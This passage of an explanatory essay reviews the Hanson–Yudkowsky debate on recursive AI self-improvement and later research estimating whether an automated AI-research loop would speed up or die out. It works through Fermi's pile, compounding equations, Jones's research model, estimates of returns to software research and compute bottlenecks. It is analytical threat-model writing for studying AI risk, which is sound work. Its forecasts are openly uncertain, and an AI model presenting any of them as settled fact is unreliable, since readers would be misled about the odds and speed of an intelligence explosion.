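This depends on a large reserve of computing power that the developers are not already using. Christiano expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time it mattered, which would make it hard for any project to suddenly increase its resources by a large factor. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent $100 billion in total on research and development and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

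### Where the comparison fails

Yudkowsky acknowledged that software improvements vary more than fissions do. An AI cannot repeat the same improvement on the same line of code, so it must invent a new one each time. He therefore did not expect its growth to be as smooth or as easy to calculate as the pile's. He thought *k* could still be useful as an average if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough.

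New improvements may also become harder to find. Fermi's pile used up hardly any of its uranium in 28 minutes, so *k* stayed almost constant. Suppose an AI starts with a *k* of 1.2, which falls by 0.02 each round as the easy improvements run out. After ten rounds, the AI makes about 2.8 times as many improvements per round as at the start. By then *k* has fallen to one, and the number of improvements per round soon begins to shrink. The pile's margin above one was more than three hundred times smaller than the AI's starting margin, but it produced a 16,000-fold increase because it lasted for about 16,000 generations.

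On the other hand, *k* might rise as an AI becomes more capable and better at finding improvements. Engineers can design a reactor so that overheating slows the reaction down, but nobody knows whether anything would similarly slow self-improvement. Even in physics, unforeseen effects can change the outcome. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of the Castle Bravo bomb test, which had three times the expected yield because the designers had not realized that one form of lithium would react. An unknown effect in Fermi's pile might have raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could respond.

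Also unlike neutrons, people can choose what to work on. A reader of the debate noted that if office workers all had to spend their time building better computer tools, a 10% gain in productivity would be enough for a chain reaction. In a real economy, most people use their tools for other work, which lowers *k*, much as the escape of neutrons does in a pile.

Other readers argued over which debater was more like Fermi. One chose Hanson, because he had an established theory that made a definite prediction, whereas Yudkowsky seemed only to be warning that such theories can fail. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and had confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Hanson had fitted a rough trend to a few historical events. The second reader added that Yudkowsky had no numerical model either.

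The second reader had the stronger argument. Fermi could say in advance where the trace would level off because he could calculate *k*, and neither debater could calculate an equivalent for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions, and they take this as a reason to stay away from the threshold. It is a good reason for caution if a threshold is nearby, but the pile provides no evidence about whether one is.

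## Recursion: improving the thing that makes the improvements

The seller of potato clocks ends each round with more potatoes but is no better at making clocks. Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for cycles that change the maker. He said this happens when someone gives an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks.

That task connects the bottom of his five-level scale to the top, as when an AI improves the algorithm that stores its own memories. Once the AI installs the better algorithm, it starts on its next problem with a better memory.

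Hanson later asked for a precise definition of recursion. Yudkowsky replied that the recursive version of a process adds a feedback loop from the final output of a chain of optimizations back to the design of an optimizer near the start of the chain. For example, the loop exists when minds, rather than evolution, make minds.

He expressed the effect of adding a loop as a change of equation. Without it,

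*y* = *f*(*t*),

so the total output *y* depends only on how much time *t* has passed. With it,

*dy*/*dt* = *f*(*y*),

so the speed at which output grows depends on how much there is already.

His example is a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, which is *y* = *mt* with *m* equal to 10. Someone who instead buys more bonds with the interest earns more each year. The equation becomes *dy*/*dt* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate, and *y* grows exponentially.

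In a longer version, a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He now takes in $100,500 a year, and a graph of his total earnings is still a straight line. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year, to about $148,000 after ten years and $324,000 after thirty. If he spent all the interest, his holdings would stay at $100,000.

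The change of equation is a rule of thumb rather than a derivation, since *f* gives an amount in the first equation and a speed in the second. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like this. He also told Hanson that if returns are less than proportional, the version with the loop will be slower than the original, but this is not generally true. If *y* = √*t*, for example, the looped version is *dy*/*dt* = √*y*. Once *y* is above zero, it grows roughly as *t*²/4, which soon overtakes √*t*.

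The equation also doesn't require a mind. An investor's brain stays the same however many bonds he buys, so the bond is a cycle but is unlike an AI that redesigns its own thinking. Much of the later argument came from using the same word for both.

### Sustained and strong

In a post of 5 December 2008, Yudkowsky set two conditions for a loop to matter. One is that it must be sustained, meaning it can repeat. The friend's single bond raises his income once, and nothing he earns afterwards raises it again.

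The loop must also be strong, meaning that a gain visibly raises later gains. To test for this, Yudkowsky imagined $10,000 falling out of the sky. If the friend's habit is to buy one $100 bond a year, he will keep doing so, and the windfall won't lastingly change what he earns. If he invests half of any money he finds, he will buy $5,000 of bonds, which at 5% pay him another $250 a year. If he invests only 0.1%, he will buy $10 of bonds and get another 50 cents a year. Yudkowsky counted that last loop as sustained, but so weak that any stronger one would easily outpace it.

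### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimizing compiler translates source code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. If programmers write the compiler in the language it translates, they can run it on itself. They might then hope to run the improved compiler on itself again, and so on.

Running an optimizing compiler on its own code usually improves it only once. The compiler can make a program faster but must not change what the program does, so the first pass produces a faster compiler that makes exactly the same translations. A second pass produces the same compiler again, so the gain does not compound.

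Yudkowsky noticed an exception. Suppose there are so many possible speedups that the compiler runs out of time before it has tried them all. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can do 20% more searching in the same time. Assume that gains are proportional to searching, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic. The second pass then adds a fifth of the first gain, making the compiler 24% faster than the original, and the third makes it 24.8% faster. The total gain, in percent, approaches

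20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.2) = 25.

The loop has a multiplication factor, *k*, of 0.2. It can repeat indefinitely, but it is so weak that nearly all of the benefit comes in the first two passes.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate with loops among tools. In his terms, one type of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other. Tools can form a ring in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the rings are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly together. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

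Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, hoped to start a burst like this, and his closest real example was Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart had proposed using computers to augment human intellect. He foresaw in detail what the tools would look like and led a skilled team that built them over many years. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software, because it would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought a useful tool needs.

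Yudkowsky's explanation was that a computer mouse is not recursive enough. He said things might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. But people still did most of the work of inventing better tools in their brains, which the tools did not change.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had underestimated how much of that work there was. For example, cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but a writer also has to come up with good sentences and arguments, and nobody can see or edit the brain processes that do this. If Engelbart had overestimated the share of a writer's intellectual effort that goes into working the typewriter by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper of Engelbart's.

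Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had pictured users as intelligent as himself. No software could make an average user that intelligent, and most software was designed by people less intelligent than Engelbart. He cited the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, where 43 people contributed over more than a year to an unimpressive menu and a couple of hundred lines of code.

Finally, a small team gets most of the advances it uses from other people. If it produces only 1% of them itself, a 50% increase in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%.

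Yudkowsky had earlier remarked that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage, which surprised Hanson. He asked whether Yudkowsky believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than a 1950s worker without them, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking of Engelbart's hope of making people more intelligent, and that what mattered was how much of any gain went into tools that could make still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

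Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, but they imply different things for AI. If Hanson is right, a self-improving AI would also need thousands of small insights, and a large community would probably find them sooner than the AI would. If Yudkowsky is right, the tools failed because people still had to do the thinking, and an AI that took over enough of it could find the small insights itself.

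### Computers from ten years later

Chip designers use computers to design the next chips, so one reader of the debate argued that Moore's law was already recursive. Yudkowsky used "Moore's law" to mean the regular doubling of computing power, which he put at roughly every eighteen months.

Yudkowsky responded with another version of the money from the sky. He imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or that they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not study. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years. But Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change only to about nineteen months with the old computers or seventeen with the new ones. He assumed that Intel spent much more on salaries and factories than on computers, and that a shortage of computing power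 was not holding its engineers back.

Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. A reader who had worked there replied that progress was probably almost proportional to computing power. Engineers relied on simulations to design chips and to make their parts smaller. They couldn't simply replace one fast processor with many slow ones, because it was hard to write software that made good use of many processors. The reader estimated that design work would go hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known that Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

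However, the reader added that the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which better computers would not speed up. Yudkowsky's guess might therefore have been about right for the number of transistors, even though it was far too low for the speed of design. A feedback loop that greatly speeds up one stage of the work can still be delayed by another stage.

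### Researchers who run on their own chips

To give an example of a clearly strong loop, Yudkowsky imagined that the chip engineers and everyone else in the economy were uploads (software copies of human brains) running on the computers they produced. Their robotic hands and sensors would also get faster, so that experiments kept pace with thought.

In the ordinary world, he wrote the speed of computers as

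*s* = *R*(*t*) = *e*<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *R* describes how research turns time into faster computers. The historical data cannot show whether progress depends on the calendar or on how long researchers have spent thinking and experimenting, because human brains run at a constant speed. Yudkowsky thought our knowledge of causes favoured the researchers' time.

For the uploads, the two come apart. Let *y* be the time they have experienced. On chips of speed *s*, they experience *s* years for every calendar year, so

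*dy*/*dt* = *s* = *R*(*y*) = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>.

This time the substitution follows from the story, because the speed that the researchers produce is also the speed at which they live. Dividing both sides by *e*<sup>*y*</sup> and integrating gives *e*<sup>−*y*</sup> = *C* − *t*, or

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

As *t* approaches *C*, the uploads' experienced time and the speed of their computers both go to infinity. If *y* starts at zero, *C* is one unit of time, which is the time computers would take to become *e* (about 2.72) times faster without the loop. If their speed would otherwise double every eighteen months, one unit is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months.

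Yudkowsky also described the process in steps, like those in Solomonoff's model. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

The two answers differ because the researchers get the faster chips at different times. In the stepwise version, they work at their old speed until a doubling is complete. In the equation, they benefit from every small improvement immediately. Their speed therefore rises from one to two during the first doubling, and they finish eighteen months of work in about thirteen months.

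| Doubling | Calendar months if gains arrive after each doubling | Calendar months if gains arrive at once |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 13 |
| Second | 9 | 6.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Total for infinitely many | 36 | 26 |

This loop easily passes the windfall test. If the uploads received chips from six doublings later, but no new knowledge, their progress would be 64 times faster in calendar time, though they might notice only that the planets seemed to move more slowly.

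Yudkowsky did not believe the infinity would occur. Known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, so *R* must stop rising exponentially at some point. He gave the example of a world in which chips stop improving in 2020 and start again only after a breakthrough in 2030. The uploads would still have to live through those ten years, but at the speed of 2020's chips. If they had started in 2008, their speed would have doubled eight times by the time chips stalled, making them 256 times faster than people. The ten-year delay would then last about two weeks on the calendar.

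He called the scenario unrealistic and, by his standards, not very interesting, because the uploads become faster but not smarter. He thought a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five. In a real society of uploads, somebody would surely try to make them more intelligent, and the improved uploads would then improve themselves further.

His most fully worked equation therefore leaves out the redesign of cognitive algorithms, which he had introduced recursion to describe. It supports the more modest claim that a trend produced by researchers working at a constant speed need not continue once their own output speeds them up. He thought it would be very strange if Moore's law kept the same exponential form when the improving computers were doing the research.

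### Why only minds?

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what made recursion special. Hanson pointed out that many innovations let people deliberately change something they could not usefully change before, and that each one adds new ways to improve everything else. He asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to mental architecture recursive, and not all of these innovations.

Yudkowsky replied that rewriting one's own code is different from inventing farming, and that people must accept this before they can argue about whether the two will have similar effects. He compared predicting self-improving AI from past growth to predicting how a bird would fly outside the atmosphere. Hanson said that almost anything new can be described either as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, so the question for him was which description was more useful.

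Better transport, for instance, connects more people, who can then specialize more. Some of them specialize in transport, which improves it further. When Yudkowsky defined recursion as a new feedback loop, Hanson replied that transport had created one. The transport loop arguably fits the equation as well as the bond does. The clearest difference is that it does not change how anyone's brain works, so Yudkowsky still had to show why changing the brain would make the loop stronger.

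Hanson then suggested two possible definitions of recursion. The first was accelerating growth, but nobody yet knows whether a self-improving AI would have it. The second was a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next, but many such loops do not make growth accelerate, and nobody knows whether this one would. Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and said that recursion was the difference between a version of a system that follows the first equation and a version that follows the second.

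Hanson asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" if a change of equation either happens or does not. Yudkowsky said he had meant that Engelbart's loop was not sustained and strong, because computers hardly sped up the work of improving computers. Hanson could not see where a small effect ended and a tremendous one began. He said Yudkowsky might be able to define that boundary in a very simple model, but it was unclear how to apply the definition to a realistic one.

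An AI can rewrite itself and still have a weak feedback loop. Yudkowsky considered EURISKO, a 1980s program that could modify its own rules, more recursive in an important sense than humans or natural selection, yet it soon ran out of improvements. He expected recursive loops almost always to either die out or explode. The definition of recursion gives no way to predict which will happen, and this is a serious gap.

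### Test near, apply far

Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's whole approach on the grounds that new theories are much too easy to invent. On 3 December he proposed a rule, "Test Near, Apply Far", which says that people should test an idea where they know a lot before relying on it where they know little. For example, someone who explains the voids in distant space by a new kind of matter should ask where that matter could be found or made nearby. Someone with a theory of how Einstein had his great insights should check whether it also explains ordinary ones.

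Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used this rule to predict the effects of human intelligence before there were any humans. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. The rule can therefore fail just when something really new is about to happen, though this doesn't make an untested theory more reliable.

Some of Yudkowsky's ideas could be tested against existing cases. He asked about tools Intel already used, and a former employee gave him an informed answer, which was very different from his guess about how much the engineers depended on their computers. Nobody could similarly check what would happen to an AI that redesigned its own way of thinking.

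Yudkowsky applied the rule to Hanson the next day. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone on as it did if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He also asked which well-tested theory Hanson used to decide. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had written in 1998, based on the standard idea that productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that machine workers in the model became cheaper over time but never faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it, too, counted as untested.

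Hanson explained that simple economic models use a single quantity for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. Yudkowsky answered that speed and numbers are not interchangeable in research, where each generation builds on the best ideas of the last. He argued that a hundred times as many people do not achieve what the original group could in a hundred times as many years. With chips a hundred times faster, a project could run a hundred times as many researchers, run the same researchers a hundred times faster, or do something in between. Since it would choose whatever worked best, the effect must be at least as great as speeding up the same researchers a hundredfold. Hanson granted that one could reasonably build a model in which researchers' speed affected the quantity of research labour in its own way.

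## Diminishing returns and whether a loop dies out or explodes

In his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), Yudkowsky explained why he expected a recursive loop either to die out or to explode. He pictured AI development as a long, uneven chain of equations. Once the chain became a loop, growth would stay at a pace people could follow only if improvements became harder to find at exactly the rate the AI became better at finding them. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and considered it extremely narrow.

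One reader objected that this is convincing only if nothing in the process pushes back against growth. Yudkowsky asked for an example of something that would, other than a law of diminishing returns that he said the historical record had nearly ruled out. But in the comments on *Sustained strong recursion*, he told Hanson that most AIs would not take off, and that a recursive process could be stuck for a billion years if its output was flat or bounded.

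In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation to describe technology in a whole economy. Researchers now apply it to AI, where it can be used to check how narrow a range of diminishing returns would keep a self-improvement loop from either dying out or exploding.

### The research equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let *R* be the research input, such as the number of researchers. With suitable units,

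growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. If it is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number makes software improve only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If *β* is 1, the percentage rate at which the same team improves software halves each time the software becomes twice as good.

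Suppose that companies double their research input every year. Software settles into steady growth when the extra research just makes up for the extra difficulty, which happens when *A* doubles *λ*/*β* times a year. This ratio is the returns parameter,

*r* = *λ* / *β*,

the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Any positive *β* produces steady growth of this kind, as long as something outside the loop keeps increasing the input. If software improved faster than the steady rate, the difficulty would rise faster too and slow it down again. Hanson's steadily growing economy therefore doesn't depend on a finely tuned *β*.

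The loop closes when AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Setting them equal gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> = *A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>.

If *r* is above one, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is exactly one, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If *r* is below one, growth slows down.

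Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>*β* − *λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1.2, that is about 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings then take

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1 / (1 − 2<sup>−0.2</sup>) ≈ 7.7

times as long as the first. With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Those times add up without limit, so growth keeps slowing but never stops.

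The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that *β* is 1.

| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Years until software is about a thousand times as efficient | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| Years until it is about a million times as efficient | 7.2 | 20 | 273 |

The ratio *r* determines whether growth speeds up, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. If *λ* were 0.6 and *β* were 0.5, *r* would still be 1.2, but all the doublings together would take about 15 times as long as the first, rather than 7.7 times.

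### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky was right that a closed loop of this kind grows at a constant rate only if *λ* and *β* are exactly equal, but the rest of his claim is much weaker.

A loop with *r* below one keeps improving. In the example with *λ* = 0.7, software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in thirty years, which is roughly the kind of progress people are used to. Yudkowsky's self-optimizing compiler stalls because it runs out of speedups, whereas in Jones's equation there is always another improvement to find, and it just takes more work.

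Values of *r* slightly above or below one are also hard to distinguish from one in practice. If *λ* is 1.02 and *β* is 1, the growth rate rises by only about 15% while software becomes a thousand times as efficient. Modeled efficiency does eventually go to infinity, but the software might reach a physical limit long before then. Over any realistic stretch of progress, a fairly wide range of *r* values therefore produces nearly exponential growth.

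"Blow up" covers several outcomes too. In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a slightly different equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of *A*. Software then outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. This might happen if each automated researcher gained a little from the work of all the others.

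Yudkowsky could answer that he was describing a choppy chain of equations, which a smooth formula can't represent. Real research may well hit sudden easy stretches and sudden obstacles. But then nobody can calculate how wide the keyhole is, and he needs another reason to think it is narrow.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the question in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and argued that the key issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Someone invests in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms and gets more or better thinking in return, which can then be used to make further improvements of the same kinds. Whether the process dies out or explodes depends on how much each round of investment returns.

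For example, suppose an AI does 1,000 hours of research in a week and becomes 10% more productive as a result. The following week it can do the equivalent of 1,100 hours. If the next 10% gain requires 1,050 hours, the AI achieves it in less than a week and the loop speeds up. If it requires 1,200, the AI needs more than a week and the loop slows down.

Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its return-on-investment curve and to say which curves the historical record had already refuted. He drew on chess programs, economic growth and the evolution of the brain, and took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the returns on brain size had been rising. Asking about curves was better than the question he had asked in 2008, because evidence can show a curve to be wrong. He had no curve of his own that could predict a date or a speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and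 big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that he expected an explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds".

The parameter *r* describes one simple family of such curves. It has the advantage that researchers can try to measure it.

### What the data say about *r*

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) is the best-known evidence on diminishing returns. It found that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took more and more research.

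Their finding shows only that *β* is above zero, not that a research loop would die out. If research input doubles every ten years while chips double in power every two, improvements are getting harder to find, but *r* is still 5. They also measured research input by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, *r* is lower when only labour increases, as would happen in an explosion driven by software alone.

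Researchers estimate *r* for software by comparing the growth rates of output and input. They usually measure output by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on some test. They measure input by counting papers, authors or staff. If both have grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of output divided by that of input.

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, made the first detailed estimates of *r* in 2024. They found a value of about 0.83 for computer chess and higher values for other fields. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of the economics of automation, treats about 1.25 as typical of Erdil and colleagues' software results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the same results suggest explosive growth in software but are inconclusive.

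Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They used the number of papers published in each field as the input. Their central estimates were all above one, as was the entire 90% interval for language models.

They had limited confidence in these estimates. A count of language papers leaves out research that spills over from other fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a type of connection used in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true *r* may be higher than the estimate. Their data on output also gave only an average growth rate over the whole period, so they had to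 assume that progress had been steady.

Other estimates come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) put *r* between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden lowered the figures to allow for a shortage of computing power, raised them because AI would become smarter as well as more numerous, and reached a median of 1.2.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of *r*. It measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run. It combines one estimate based on the prices of freely available models with three from training, which together imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of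 these rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an *r* of about 1.07.

| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several fields of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Earlier estimates, adjusted by judgement |
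| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running models |

Every range includes values on both sides of one, except the language-model interval and the range from Eth and Davidson. The estimates are not independent, since the Forethought papers draw heavily on Epoch's. They rule out returns so poor that a loop would obviously die out, but they do not show that it would explode. Several central values are close to one, where growth stays nearly exponential for a long time. With *β* = 1 and *λ* = 1.07, for instance, progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast after a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

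Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what the more optimistic estimates would mean. They averaged over the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied, which gave a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. This calculation assumes that AI has fully automated AI research, that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

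They also gave reasons to think that *r* might be lower. All the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements help more at larger scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but much smaller ones in small runs. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore have come from adding chips, and a loop on fixed hardware would not have those gains. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools.

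### A loop that speeds up and then slows down

Software efficiency must have some limit, so *r* cannot stay above one forever. Davidson and Houlden built this limit into a simulation that begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. They guessed that the company could then make its software between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching the limit. In their model, *r* falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the limit.

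Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement, or about 33 doublings. Then *r* drops below one after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. Progress speeds up for the first sixth of the doublings and slows down for the rest. A loop can therefore explode first and die out later, a possibility that Yudkowsky's two outcomes don't include.

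Such a loop could still be very fast. Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and a chance of about 20% that it would compress more than ten. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and had little confidence in the specific numbers, especially the distance to the limit.

Much of the speed-up comes at the moment of automation. Their median guess was that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast, because so much more research labour would be available. Suppose that *r* is only 0.7, with *β* = 1, and that software had previously doubled in efficiency every eight months. The first doubling after automation takes one month, and each later one takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Progress falls back to its old pace after ten doublings. Those ten doublings make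 software a thousand times as efficient in thirty months, instead of the 80 months they would have taken at the old pace. By the definition, this loop is dying out from the first day, even though progress stays faster than its old pace throughout those thirty months.

### More researchers or better ones?

All these estimates treat better software as a larger workforce, whereas an intelligence explosion in Good's sense involves minds that can do what earlier minds could not. Ho and Whitfill remarked that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

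Ability is harder to measure than efficiency because it has no natural unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear when measured in Elo. Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Whether chess programs show diminishing returns therefore depends partly on which measure is used in the equation.

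Tadepalli avoided this problem by treating research as a large number of tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can. He defined capability as the share that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A self-sustaining explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, as slow physical experiments can limit chip-making however fast the design work goes. If only capability improves, a fixed number of automated researchers has to cover more and more tasks. The share of tasks left to people has to shrink fast enough, but AI does not have to take over the last one by any particular date.

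Tadepalli estimated how fast it shrinks using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research that only people could do before.

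Capability then passes easily, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of one. But the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and the method assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and no longer ones. People may remain in the loop for reasons other than task length, such as better judgement about which short experiments are worth running.

When Tadepalli drew each uncertain number at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

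### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models. Better software can supply more automated researchers, but not more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli left this constraint out of his model.

Training that needs less compute doesn't let the same chips run more experiments if ideas have to be tried on models nearly as large as the best ones. The same software improvement also makes the leading models larger, measured by what their training achieves, so the experiments have to grow with them.

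How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution (*σ*), which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this measure to research labour and computing power. If *σ* is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough clever researchers could make up for a lack of chips, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits what the other can contribute.

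The intermediate case, with *σ* equal to one, is called Cobb-Douglas. Extra labour always helps, but by less than it would if chips increased too. Ho and Whitfill estimated that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. In a Cobb-Douglas model, research input is then proportional to

*K*<sup>2/3</sup> × *L*<sup>1/3</sup>,

where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour. Eight times the labour only doubles the input. With *K* fixed, the returns parameter is a third of what it would otherwise be, so their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. All their other central estimates end up below one as well.

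If *σ* is below one, there is a ceiling. Choose units so that computing power and labour are both 1 today, and give them equal weight. Research input is then

*R* = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

When *ρ* is negative, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour increases. With *K* still at 1, research input can therefore never exceed 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>.

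| Elasticity *σ* | *ρ* | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated the objection with the value of −0.2, at which even an unlimited supply of AIs, however capable, would make software progress only about thirty times as fast as today. That limit assumes improvements are as hard to find as they are now. As they become harder to find, the maximum pace falls, whatever the value of *r*. A value of *σ* below one therefore rules out an endless explosion on fixed hardware, but it may still allow a very large burst of progress. Epoch researchers who raised the objection acknowledged that they knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research.

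Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from labour and chips being substitutes to their being such strict complements that extra labour is useless without extra chips. Which estimate is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if they do, the available data suggest an explosion from software alone is impossible. But they found mixed evidence that experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones and might get better at it.

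Another argument against low values of *σ* is historical. The amount of computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude. If computing power and researchers were strong complements, one of them should by now have become a hard limit on progress, and that doesn't seem to have happened. The argument is weaker if progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best models, because a company that buys more chips also trains larger models and may not be able to run more of these experiments than before.

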